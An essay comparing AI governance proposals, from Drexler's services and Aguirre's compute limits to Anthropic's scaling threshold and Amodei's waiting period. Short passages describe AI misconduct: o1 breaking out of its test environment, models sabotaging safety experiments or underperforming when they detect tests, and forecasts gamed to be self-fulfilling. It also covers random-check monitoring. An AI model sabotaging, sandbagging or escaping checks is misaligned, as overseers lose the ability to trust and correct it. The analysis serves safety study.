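In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI as a whole could become general, and even superintelligent, without any single general agent. He calls this "comprehensive AI services". Sotala (2020), following a summary of Drexler's report, defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task and produces a limited result, with fixed limits on its time and resources. A translation service might know more history, chemistry and engineering than any person, but it would use this knowledge only to translate.

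The generality comes from another service, which develops new services. Suppose a hospital wants a system to plan its nurses' shifts. One service interprets the request and clarifies anything unclear with the hospital, others propose and build designs, and competing services check them for faults. People choose among the results. After the release, another service collects complaints for the next version. Together, the services can take on tasks that nobody planned for, though each one does not change after release and has no aims beyond its own job.

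Many people had assumed that rapid self-improvement requires an agent that rewrites itself. Drexler's argument against this has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate human tasks bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Therefore advances in AI will let people automate those parts too, which will speed up further advances.

The tasks of AI research are only loosely connected. A system that designs chips doesn't need to be able to write benchmarks, and neither task requires a system that pursues goals in the outside world. Drexler concludes that AI research could produce self-transforming agents but doesn't need them. The argument seems sound, but it shows only that developers could do without such agents. It also doesn't reduce concerns about speed, since Drexler himself says that AI services alone could produce an intelligence explosion.

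He expects the boundaries between services to help with safety, because people can monitor what crosses them. A system that organizes food production would normally call on services for cooking and delivery. If it called on one for making nerve poisons, the request could set off an alarm, even if nobody understood how the system worked inside.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of this picture. AI research at OpenAI is becoming automated task by task, and agents there are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves finished models. But the same general models do all these jobs. Companies often make a specialized product by giving a general model instructions, tools and some extra training. A legal assistant made this way may have most of the underlying model's abilities, and a determined user might get around the limits that keep it narrow.

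Drexler accepted in 2023 that language models had significantly weakened his claim that one general system would be harder to build than many services. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than many services. One reply is that many people would pay a lot for an agent they could simply tell to make money. The AI that ran a shop in San Francisco was close to such an agent. Its losses suggest that these agents were not yet worth having, but its use shows that people will try them before they work.

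Drexler acknowledges that danger would remain under his model. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that good services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He expects somebody to build them unless others actively prevent it.

### Restricting three properties together

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre says he thinks the most acute risks arise in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (skill at cognitive tasks). By his definitions, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while an expert system that answers questions on any subject is general and skilled but passive. Aguirre would permit systems with two of the properties, under supervision, and keep the strictest rules for those with all three.

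| The system is strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Siri | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | GPT-4 (generality), AlphaFold (intelligence) | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | MuZero, which masters many games | Registration | Approved evidence that the risk of major harm is low enough, and independent audits |
| All three | None at the time | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
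| Anything above the computing limits | None at the time | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they were not at fault. They could escape it by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. This would make safer designs cheaper to sell. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Aguirre agrees that preventing large-scale harm requires regulation.

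As a backstop, Aguirre proposes that no model use more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) in training, or run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. He calls computing power a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He uses it because officials can count it, while people will never agree on exactly when a system becomes AGI. Computing power is also easier to control than software. One company makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced chips, another manufactures most of the chips, and the chips could require regular permission to keep running.

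The training limit was higher than any model had reached by early 2025, and about 50 times the estimate for GPT-4. Narrow systems could stay far below it, since AlphaFold used roughly a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. The speed limit is close to what Aguirre thinks OpenAI's o3 model would have needed to solve ARC puzzles as fast as people do. He estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on a puzzle that takes a person 10 to 100 seconds, or about 10^20 FLOP per second.

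A fixed limit would weaken quickly, as Aguirre acknowledges. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for general models, 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2028 would achieve the performance that required about 31 times as much computing in March 2025. A regulator would have to cut the limit by 60% a year to keep its effect constant.

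The speed limit may also be less strict than it appears. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes proof, about 410,000 tokens a second. A network typically performs about two operations per active weight for each token. If the model used a trillion weights for each token, the ten thousand agents together ran at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second, less than a hundredth of the limit. Processing what they read would add to this, but perhaps not enough to reach the limit. Aguirre's figure for GPT-4, 560 trillion operations per token, would put the project at more than twice the limit, but it seems hundreds of times too high for a model with about a trillion weights.

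Most of the restrictions would therefore have to come from the tiers, which would already affect products on sale. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can *easily make it* perform long tasks without much oversight. By that standard, the flagship models of November 2026 are probably strong in all three properties, even though they fall well short of his definition of full AGI.

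### Knowledge without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would be broad and skilled but have no goals. It would explain the world without acting in it. One part would propose theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions, stating how uncertain the answers are. Bengio's team suggests using the system to help build even smarter AI safely, a job they consider especially dangerous to give to agents.

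A system that only makes predictions can still learn to influence the world if its training rewards predictions that come true. Suppose a model forecasts whether a bank will fail and is trained with the same −log *p* penalty as language models, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the bank has an even chance of failing and the model forecasts 50%, its penalty is about 0.69. If the model publicly forecasts a 99% chance of failure, frightened depositors may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail, which reduces the penalty to about 0.01. Repeated training on such cases would favour alarming forecasts.

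Bengio and colleagues propose two safeguards against this. They would train the model on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, so that it is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. They would also restrict the model to counterfactual questions. For example, a user could ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast. Both measures address Bostrom's worry that an oracle might make the world easier to predict.

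A user could still turn a Scientist AI's answers into actions. Someone could ask what a skilled hacker would do next, have a program carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. That loop is an agent, even if the model alone is not. Gwern took this kind of problem more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could imitate an agent. A Scientist AI with broad enough knowledge might count as strongly autonomous under Aguirre's definition, because it would be so easy to convert into an agent. Its safety would depend partly on who could use it and what software they could connect to it.

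### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern's main objection to all such plans is that people will prefer agents. He argues that drivers would rather arrive without having to drive than get directions. Requiring human approval also slows a fast agent down. If an agent takes two seconds for each of 400 actions, it finishes in about 13 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each action, the approvals add 200 minutes, so a competitor who skips them finishes 16 times as fast.

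His account of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers, shows how the human role can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

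Drexler answers that speed matters most for small tactical decisions, while quality matters more for strategic ones. A person who spent ten minutes on each of three major choices in the 400-action task would add only half an hour. A system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, so leaders would lose little by making the final choice themselves. This is a good reply where a few choices determine the outcome, but it works less well if the danger lies in the details, as it might in a large program that nobody has read in full.

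So far the market has favored agents, as Gwern predicted. OpenAI promoted Astra by showing it working on several errands at once, and one engineer supervised the agents that ported nearly 49,000 lines of code a day. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies make their models more agentic because users want it. It adds that training models to be effective can also make them more agentic, even if no one intends it, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

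People are still involved. Someone stepped in during over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI, and Google's engineers fully delegated only about one code change in eight. But these people seem to be there mainly because the agents still make mistakes. If so, companies under ordinary commercial pressure will remove them as the agents improve, unless a rule requires them to stay.

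A tool might even recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. A company that wanted to cut its purchasing costs might get the advice to connect the system to its bank account and let it negotiate. The tool could recommend this without deceiving anyone, because the advice could be correct.

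Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools because they can choose what data to collect. Suppose a system must find an alloy's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. If the system can choose the temperature for each test, it can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests, because 2^10 is 1,024. If it can only study results at random temperatures, it will need a thousand or more results. He adds that an agent can choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

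This argument counts more against a completely passive AI than against Drexler's services, which could choose their own tests within a bounded task. Gwern uses "action" so broadly that it includes a network selecting which parts of its input to focus on. Every modern language model does that, and none of the proposals would forbid it. Language models gained much of their ability by predicting fixed text, without acting in the outside world. Reinforcement learning then added a great deal in mathematics and programming, so a developer who gave it up would probably end up with a weaker system in those fields. Much of that training relies on automatic checks, such as verifying a proof, and doesn't require a system to pursue goals among people.

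### What a regulator could measure

A legal limit on autonomy or breadth needs a test that shows when a system has crossed it. Existing tests cover some of the proposals much better than others.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Closest available test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracles and tools | Autonomy | Inspecting what the system can connect to | Users can add a harness |
| Drexler's services | Autonomy of each part, but not breadth of the whole | Success on the assigned task, and records of which services call which | Many safe parts may behave unexpectedly together |
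| Aguirre's three-part test | Autonomy, breadth and depth in combination | Time horizons, ability profiles and expert-level benchmarks | The result depends on the tasks and pass marks |
| Aguirre's computing limits | Depth and speed, indirectly | Counting operations | The same ability needs less computing each year |
| Scientist AI | Goals and autonomy | No established test | Good answers don't show that a system has no goals |

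A legal definition of strong autonomy would have to specify the kind of work it covers. Suppose a regulator set the threshold at 80% success on tasks that take a person an hour. The best model passed that threshold on METR's tasks by April 2026, when its 80% horizon reached three hours, but on OpenAI's own research work in October, the estimated 80% horizon was only about 16 minutes. A legal definition of breadth would have the same problem, since Majumdar's objection that generality depends on the mix of tasks applies there too.

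Developers would also have a new reason to score badly. They now compete for high scores, so outsiders can usually assume that a published result is close to the best the developer could get. Under Aguirre's rules, a low autonomy score could save a company from strict liability, so the company might test its model with a poor harness or train it to stop early when it recognized the test. Regulators would need their own testers, with enough access and time to find out what the model could do with a good harness.

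Researchers could test Scientist AI for goals by asking it the same factual question many times while varying what they tell it about how people will use the answer. If the probability it gave that a bridge is safe changed when it was told that a low figure would lead people to replace the AI with another model, that would be evidence of a goal. Consistent answers would be weaker evidence that it has no goals, because it might detect the test or have a goal that the questions didn't cover.

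None of these measures establishes how dangerous a narrow system can be. Aguirre says an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is passive and can do nothing else. Anthropic already restricts access to Mythos 5.2 partly by field. Testing for a particular dangerous skill is easier than testing for generality, but testers have to know in advance which skills to look for.

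## Plans that depend on which capabilities arrive first and how fast

Aguirre would restrict systems that are broad, skilled and autonomous, whether they arrive next year or in twenty years. Other writers assume that somebody will build such systems and ask what people should do beforehand. Their advice depends on how quickly AI improves and on whether its useful abilities arrive before its dangerous ones.

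### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine the past hundred years of technological change compressed into ten. At that pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, and less than four months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from Hiroshima. Parliaments, courts and human judgment would mostly still work at their usual speed.

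MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this because AI could soon do research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They combine growth in computing power with gains in efficiency and estimate that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year if recent trends continue. If AI started out doing 1% as much research as people do, it would match them in 17 months at that growth rate and do 25 times as much a year later. If AI research effort grew only fivefold a year, reaching 25 times the human level would take almost five years instead of two and a half.

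The plan depends on the judgment that AI will be able to replace researchers, including at the parts of the work that are hard to check. One of those parts is choosing which experiments are worth running, and a million copies of a system that does this badly would mostly waste computing power.

Fast progress would bring many problems at once, such as new weapons, AI-assisted seizures of power and the question of whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration. One might leave these to an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people intend, since it would presumably solve them better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse give four reasons why this often won't work:

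- Some problems arise before there is any superintelligence to help. A small group could use merely good AI to take over a government.
- Some opportunities close early. Rivals may agree to share power only while none of them knows who will be ahead.
- Early decisions set precedents, for example on whether an AI system can own property.
- Some solutions take time however good the advice is, because people still have to negotiate a treaty and ratify it.

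By the same reasoning, people can postpone a problem that arises late and allows them to correct mistakes, such as how to tax an industry that doesn't exist yet.

If progress is slow, early work on these problems will have taken some effort and probably done little harm. A mistake about the order of events would be worse. If superintelligence arrives but nobody can trust its advice, people will still face every problem they postponed, with less time to solve it.

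### Able to help but not yet able to take over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks AI should help with safety well before it is superintelligent. In *AI for AI Safety* (2025), he describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the safety loop, AI improves the methods for making systems safe, measuring their risks and holding back development when necessary. He wants the safety loop to run at least as fast as the capabilities loop.

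Relying on AI systems to help with safety requires what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", a period in which the systems are capable enough to help a great deal but couldn't take power from people taking precautions against them. He doesn't assume that this period will occur or last long enough. People might be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and a system with its own aims might deliberately do poor work on safety while working well on everything else. The useful abilities might also come too late.

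Random checks give some protection against sabotage. Suppose a model ruins 10 of 1,000 safety experiments and people carefully repeat 100 chosen at random. They have about a 65% chance of repeating at least one of the ruined ones. But this method works only for experiments with definite results. People can't check a subtly misleading argument that a new model is honest by rerunning it.

As of 2026, models can complete long attacks on simulated networks, and they are excellent at formal proofs, which could help make software secure. But according to METR's staff, none of the evaluations that models designed were useful, and designing evaluations is central to safety research. If this unevenness continues, AI could become dangerous in some respects before it can do the safety work that people most need.

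Faster progress also shortens the period. Doubling the pace would cut a year-long period to six months. Carlsmith therefore wants to slow capabilities progress during the period, so that safety work has time to pay off. If there is no such period, a company that counted on AI's help will have put off stopping until it was too late to stop safely.

### Changing the order on purpose

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that people can make particular AI applications arrive sooner. They recommend tools for forecasting, negotiating and verifying agreements, and safety research. Developers could collect training data for these tools, build suitable harnesses, set aside computing power and prepare future users.

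Getting a defensive tool even a few months sooner could matter. Suppose AI would make it easy to design a dangerous virus 24 months from now, and easy to detect outbreaks early 28 months from now. Bringing the detection tool forward by six months would make it available two months before the viruses became easy to design.

Their plan assumes that developers can speed up one ability without speeding up the rest equally. It should work well in Epoch's "contingent" world, where each ability improves because somebody pays for it. It would work less well in the "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives all the others and a better model makes the virus and the detector arrive closer together in time. Claudiness suggests that developers can shift a model's strengths, though perhaps only slightly. Developers can still choose which harnesses to build, and public-health agencies can prepare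 for a working detector.

Abilities that a program can check are also easier to develop quickly. A developer can train a model on millions of formal proofs, but nobody can run a million real peace negotiations to see which agreements hold. If the most useful tools are also the hardest to train, spending money on them will speed them up less than the plan assumes. Some of that money would also improve general models, which would make the dangerous uses possible sooner.

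### The cost of waiting

All three plans treat extra time as valuable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers the harm caused by delay. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 60 million people die each year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by developing treatments for ageing.

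In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's in a rich country, and they could expect about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *p* of disaster, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

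which is true whenever *p* is below about 97%.

This only compares launching now with never launching. The harder choice is whether to launch now or later, when the system might be safer. Suppose the risk is 20% today and one person in 40 dies each year, the constant rate that matches a life expectancy of 40 years. Launching now gives each person an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. Launching a year later does equally well if the risk has fallen to about 18% by then. At the actual annual death rate, about 0.75%, the risk only has to fall to 19.5%. Waiting makes sense as long as safety research reduces the risk faster than that.

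Bostrom's fuller models also account for safety progress and quality of life, and they give less weight to distant years. Under many assumptions, the best strategy in these models is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pausing at that point is useful because researchers would probably learn more about a system's dangers by studying the finished system than by speculating about it beforehand.

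The 97% limit depends heavily on what superintelligence could do for medicine. If it doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the limit would be 50%, and if it added ten years, 20%. A system's abilities in mathematics and programming don't show how much it could extend life, because a treatment for ageing needs laboratory work and trials that may take years. The late pause also depends on a company being able to have the system without using it. If the company set it to work on its successor during the pause, the pause would add to the danger.

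Bostrom explicitly counts only people who are alive now. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept far longer delays, because extinction would prevent all of those lives and a delay would not. He argued in 2003 that, on this view, reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speed.

### Slow adoption and strong defences

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, and they doubt there will be a sudden launch to plan around. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, which would give society time to notice and address problems.

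"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, over rules that keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such rules are hard to enforce as models get cheaper, and they create a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. A model also often lacks the context needed to determine whether a use is harmful. A request for a persuasive email may not reveal whether the recipient is a customer or the victim of a fraud. An email provider can see that a thousand strangers received the same message, so a filter there may work better than a restriction on the model.

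Most of these defences would be worth having however fast AI improves, but they are adequate only if change is slow. If hospitals take 60 days on average to install a security update, and attackers take 90 days to exploit the flaw it fixes, most hospitals will be safe. But if AI cuts the attackers' time to a day, better filters and more staff may not make up the difference before a serious attack.

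The main evidence against the slow view comes from inside AI companies, which can adopt their own products without waiting for customers or regulators. For example, METR estimates, with some uncertainty, that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that adoption takes time even inside AI companies, since in September Google's engineers fully delegated only about one code change in eight to AI.

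### Would faster research keep getting faster?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad challenges the idea behind the fastest forecasts, that self-improving AI would soon become vastly more intelligent than people. He argues that so large a claim needs strong evidence, that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe it, and that there are several reasons to doubt it. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and computers need materials and energy. Large increases in computing power have also often produced much smaller gains in performance. In chess, for example, repeated doublings have added a roughly steady number of rating points.

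Thorstad cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That increase was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more work than the last (18^(1/21) is about 1.15). This makes the finding a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion than it first appears.

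Suppose AI does the research, and each doubling of its capability also doubles the research it can do. If the next doubling takes *k* times as much work as the last, it takes

*k* / 2

times as long. With *k* at 1.15, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. Progress slows down only if *k* is above 2.

Thorstad's remaining points count against this calculation. Doubling an AI's measured capability may not double the useful research it does. If each doubling adds 30% to useful research, the next takes 1.15/1.3, or 88%, as long as the last, but if it adds only 10%, the next takes about 5% longer. New chips also need factories, which AI can't build by thinking alone. The example therefore shows that ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself prevent an explosion, but it doesn't address the other obstacles.

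Few of the plans depend on an explosion as extreme as the one Thorstad argues against. MacAskill and Moorhouse's plan depends on one unusually fast decade, and Carlsmith's argument can matter at any speed if dangerous abilities come first. METR's doubling is also consistent with Thorstad's view, because a pace can double and then level off. His criticism is most damaging to predictions that a doubling this year will lead to much larger increases next year.

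### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company plans to do as its models become more dangerous. One of its thresholds concerns automated research and involves a judgment about speed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet this threshold, one of which is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not seem close to this.

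The other is a doubling of the pace, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline rate. The baseline takes account of the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

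Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already met the threshold, because METR had found roughly a doubling and attributed most of it to AI. Anthropic's own position changed over two weeks, according to documents from its planned share sale that Zinner quotes. On 26 October it warned investors that it might recognize a significant acceleration only in hindsight. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

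The case was close even in the summer, when Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. No available method can reliably tell 1.97 from 2, since METR's interval for its later estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that treated 2 as a sharp line could end up on either side of it by changing a detail of the analysis.

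Including expectations lets the trigger activate earlier, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. It also makes the trigger harder to check, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, and Zinner notes that METR could not publish some material, including forecasts for future models.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company planned to record all its critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also planned much stronger security and regular tests of whether its models are aligned. It recommends tougher measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments,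 because the company could change it at any time.

Anthropic's chief executive said on 30 November that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). It would wait longer if the improvements weren't good enough by then. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, and over a hundred more were to follow. Smaller research projects continued.

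Dario Amodei said that the delay was not a response to any incident and presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). A six-week delay is a real disadvantage in a competitive market. But outsiders can't tell how much it slows progress, because the company may use the staff and computing power intended for the new model to improve its methods in the meantime.

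### A limit on prediction error

In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed perplexity, which developers already measure during training, as a common measure for setting limits.

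Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Its logarithm, log-perplexity, is the average −log *p* penalty per token, the quantity developers reduce in training. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to this number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which is more predictable than most writing. The third column below converts them into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the right token.

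| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Converse fluently |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in writing |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | At least 45% | Do advanced work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model OpenAI tested on open problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematical results |
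| A range Pachocki expects to reach | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The steps look small because they are measured per token. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability of the right token rises from 40% to 47%. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the better model gives the whole text a probability about *e*^150, or 10^65, times as high.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will exceed until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He thinks AI might bring a sudden run of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as it did in mathematics, and that safety research would probably not keep up. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence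 Metric* (2026) points out that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

His measure has a practical advantage over AECI scores and time horizons. Developers can follow prediction error while a model is still training, so they could stop a run before it crossed the limit, without first having to finish and test the model.

But much progress doesn't show up in perplexity. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time, reinforcement learning and written reasoning turned chatbots into agents that could work for hours. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level would have permitted nearly all of this. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and wants to use other measurements as well.

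Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model's tokens average 4 bytes and its log-perplexity is 0.80, while another's average 5 bytes and its log-perplexity is 0.95. The second model predicts the text slightly better despite its higher score, because its log-perplexity per byte is 0.19, against 0.20 for the first. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's own data with the same tokens. It reported 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other companies would need a score per byte and shared test data that none of them had trained on.

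Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, since some text is unpredictable even in principle. If the floor were 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Equal steps on the scale may therefore bring very unequal gains in ability. Pachocki says that OpenAI could not tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level. A limit could still work as a precaution, but nobody could tell from the number alone what dangers lay just beyond it.

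Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the steep recent part of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Cotra nevertheless welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 improvement to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. A perplexity limit would apply whatever caused the improvement, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires someone to work out how much of the progress was due to AI.

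### A waiting period between generations

Amodei prefers to limit how fast each model can help build the next. His September essay asked for evaluators with employee-level access, cooperation between democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and international coordination with China. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang and Donald Trump opposed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete pause. He thinks it would be infeasible, let authoritarian states get ahead and delay great benefits.

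Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes five principles for a law. Frontier companies would have to assess risks when they start to train a new model or use it internally, not just when they release it. They would have to accept outside testing and independent evaluators. Regulators could block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safety measures. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says could grow longer.

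In the earlier example, successive steps took six months, three months and so on, and all of them fit into one year. If progress really compounded like this and each step required a new model, a fixed wait before each model could help with the next would have a large effect on the total time.

| Waiting period after each step | Time for four steps |
|---|---|
| None | 11¼ months |
| 14 days | About 13 months |
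| 60 days | About 19 months |
| 90 days | About 23 months |

Without the wait, later steps take almost no time. With a 90-day wait, each step takes at least three months however capable the models become, so at most about four fit in a year. The rule would also matter at today's pace. Anthropic finished three internal models between July and October, so 90 days is probably longer than the current interval between models.

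The rule limits the number of steps but not their size. A company could save up its improvements for one very large advance, or avoid the wait by releasing a series of models, none "much more capable" than the last. A regulator would need a measure of the difference between models, and both AECI and perplexity have the weaknesses described above. Amodei would let a qualified government agency set the capability levels at which a model is blocked, and Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for them.

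### Does any trigger need a verdict on AGI?

Some older triggers were tied to AGI. Microsoft's rights once depended on whether OpenAI had reached it, and OpenAI still promises in its charter to help a rival that comes close. The proposals of November 2026 use narrower criteria.

| Trigger | What someone has to judge | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | Whether progress has doubled or soon will, and how much is due to AI | Stronger security, monitoring and testing |
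| Pachocki's limit | Whether prediction error has fallen below an agreed level | No further advance until monitoring improves |
| Amodei's waiting period | Whether a model is much more capable than the last | 60 to 90 days without using it to advance its successors |
| Amodei's capability levels | Whether safety measures match a model's abilities | Regulators could block training, use or release |

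None of these requires anyone to decide whether the system is general. A model that excelled only at AI research could double Anthropic's pace and meet the company's threshold. It would not count as general under Hendrycks and colleagues' test or most job-based definitions, yet it could be more dangerous than an assistant that did every office job moderately well.

Most of the five accounts also don't need the term "AGI". Carlsmith needs to know whether AI can do useful safety research and whether it could defeat people's precautions, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt need to know about a few tools. Bostrom comes closest to needing a verdict on whether a system is AGI, because his advice to go quickly and then pause works only if someone recognizes when to stop. Even then, the relevant question is whether the finished system could cause a catastrophe or cure ageing, which a company could investigate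 without first agreeing with anyone on what AGI means.

Disagreements about breadth would remain, because every trigger depends on a choice of tasks or text. Anthropic's pace comes largely from well-specified tasks, and Pachocki's figures come from code. A company that improved mainly at programming could meet both triggers while its models stayed poor at the judgment that open-ended research requires. Rapid progress in persuasion or biology might hardly change either number.
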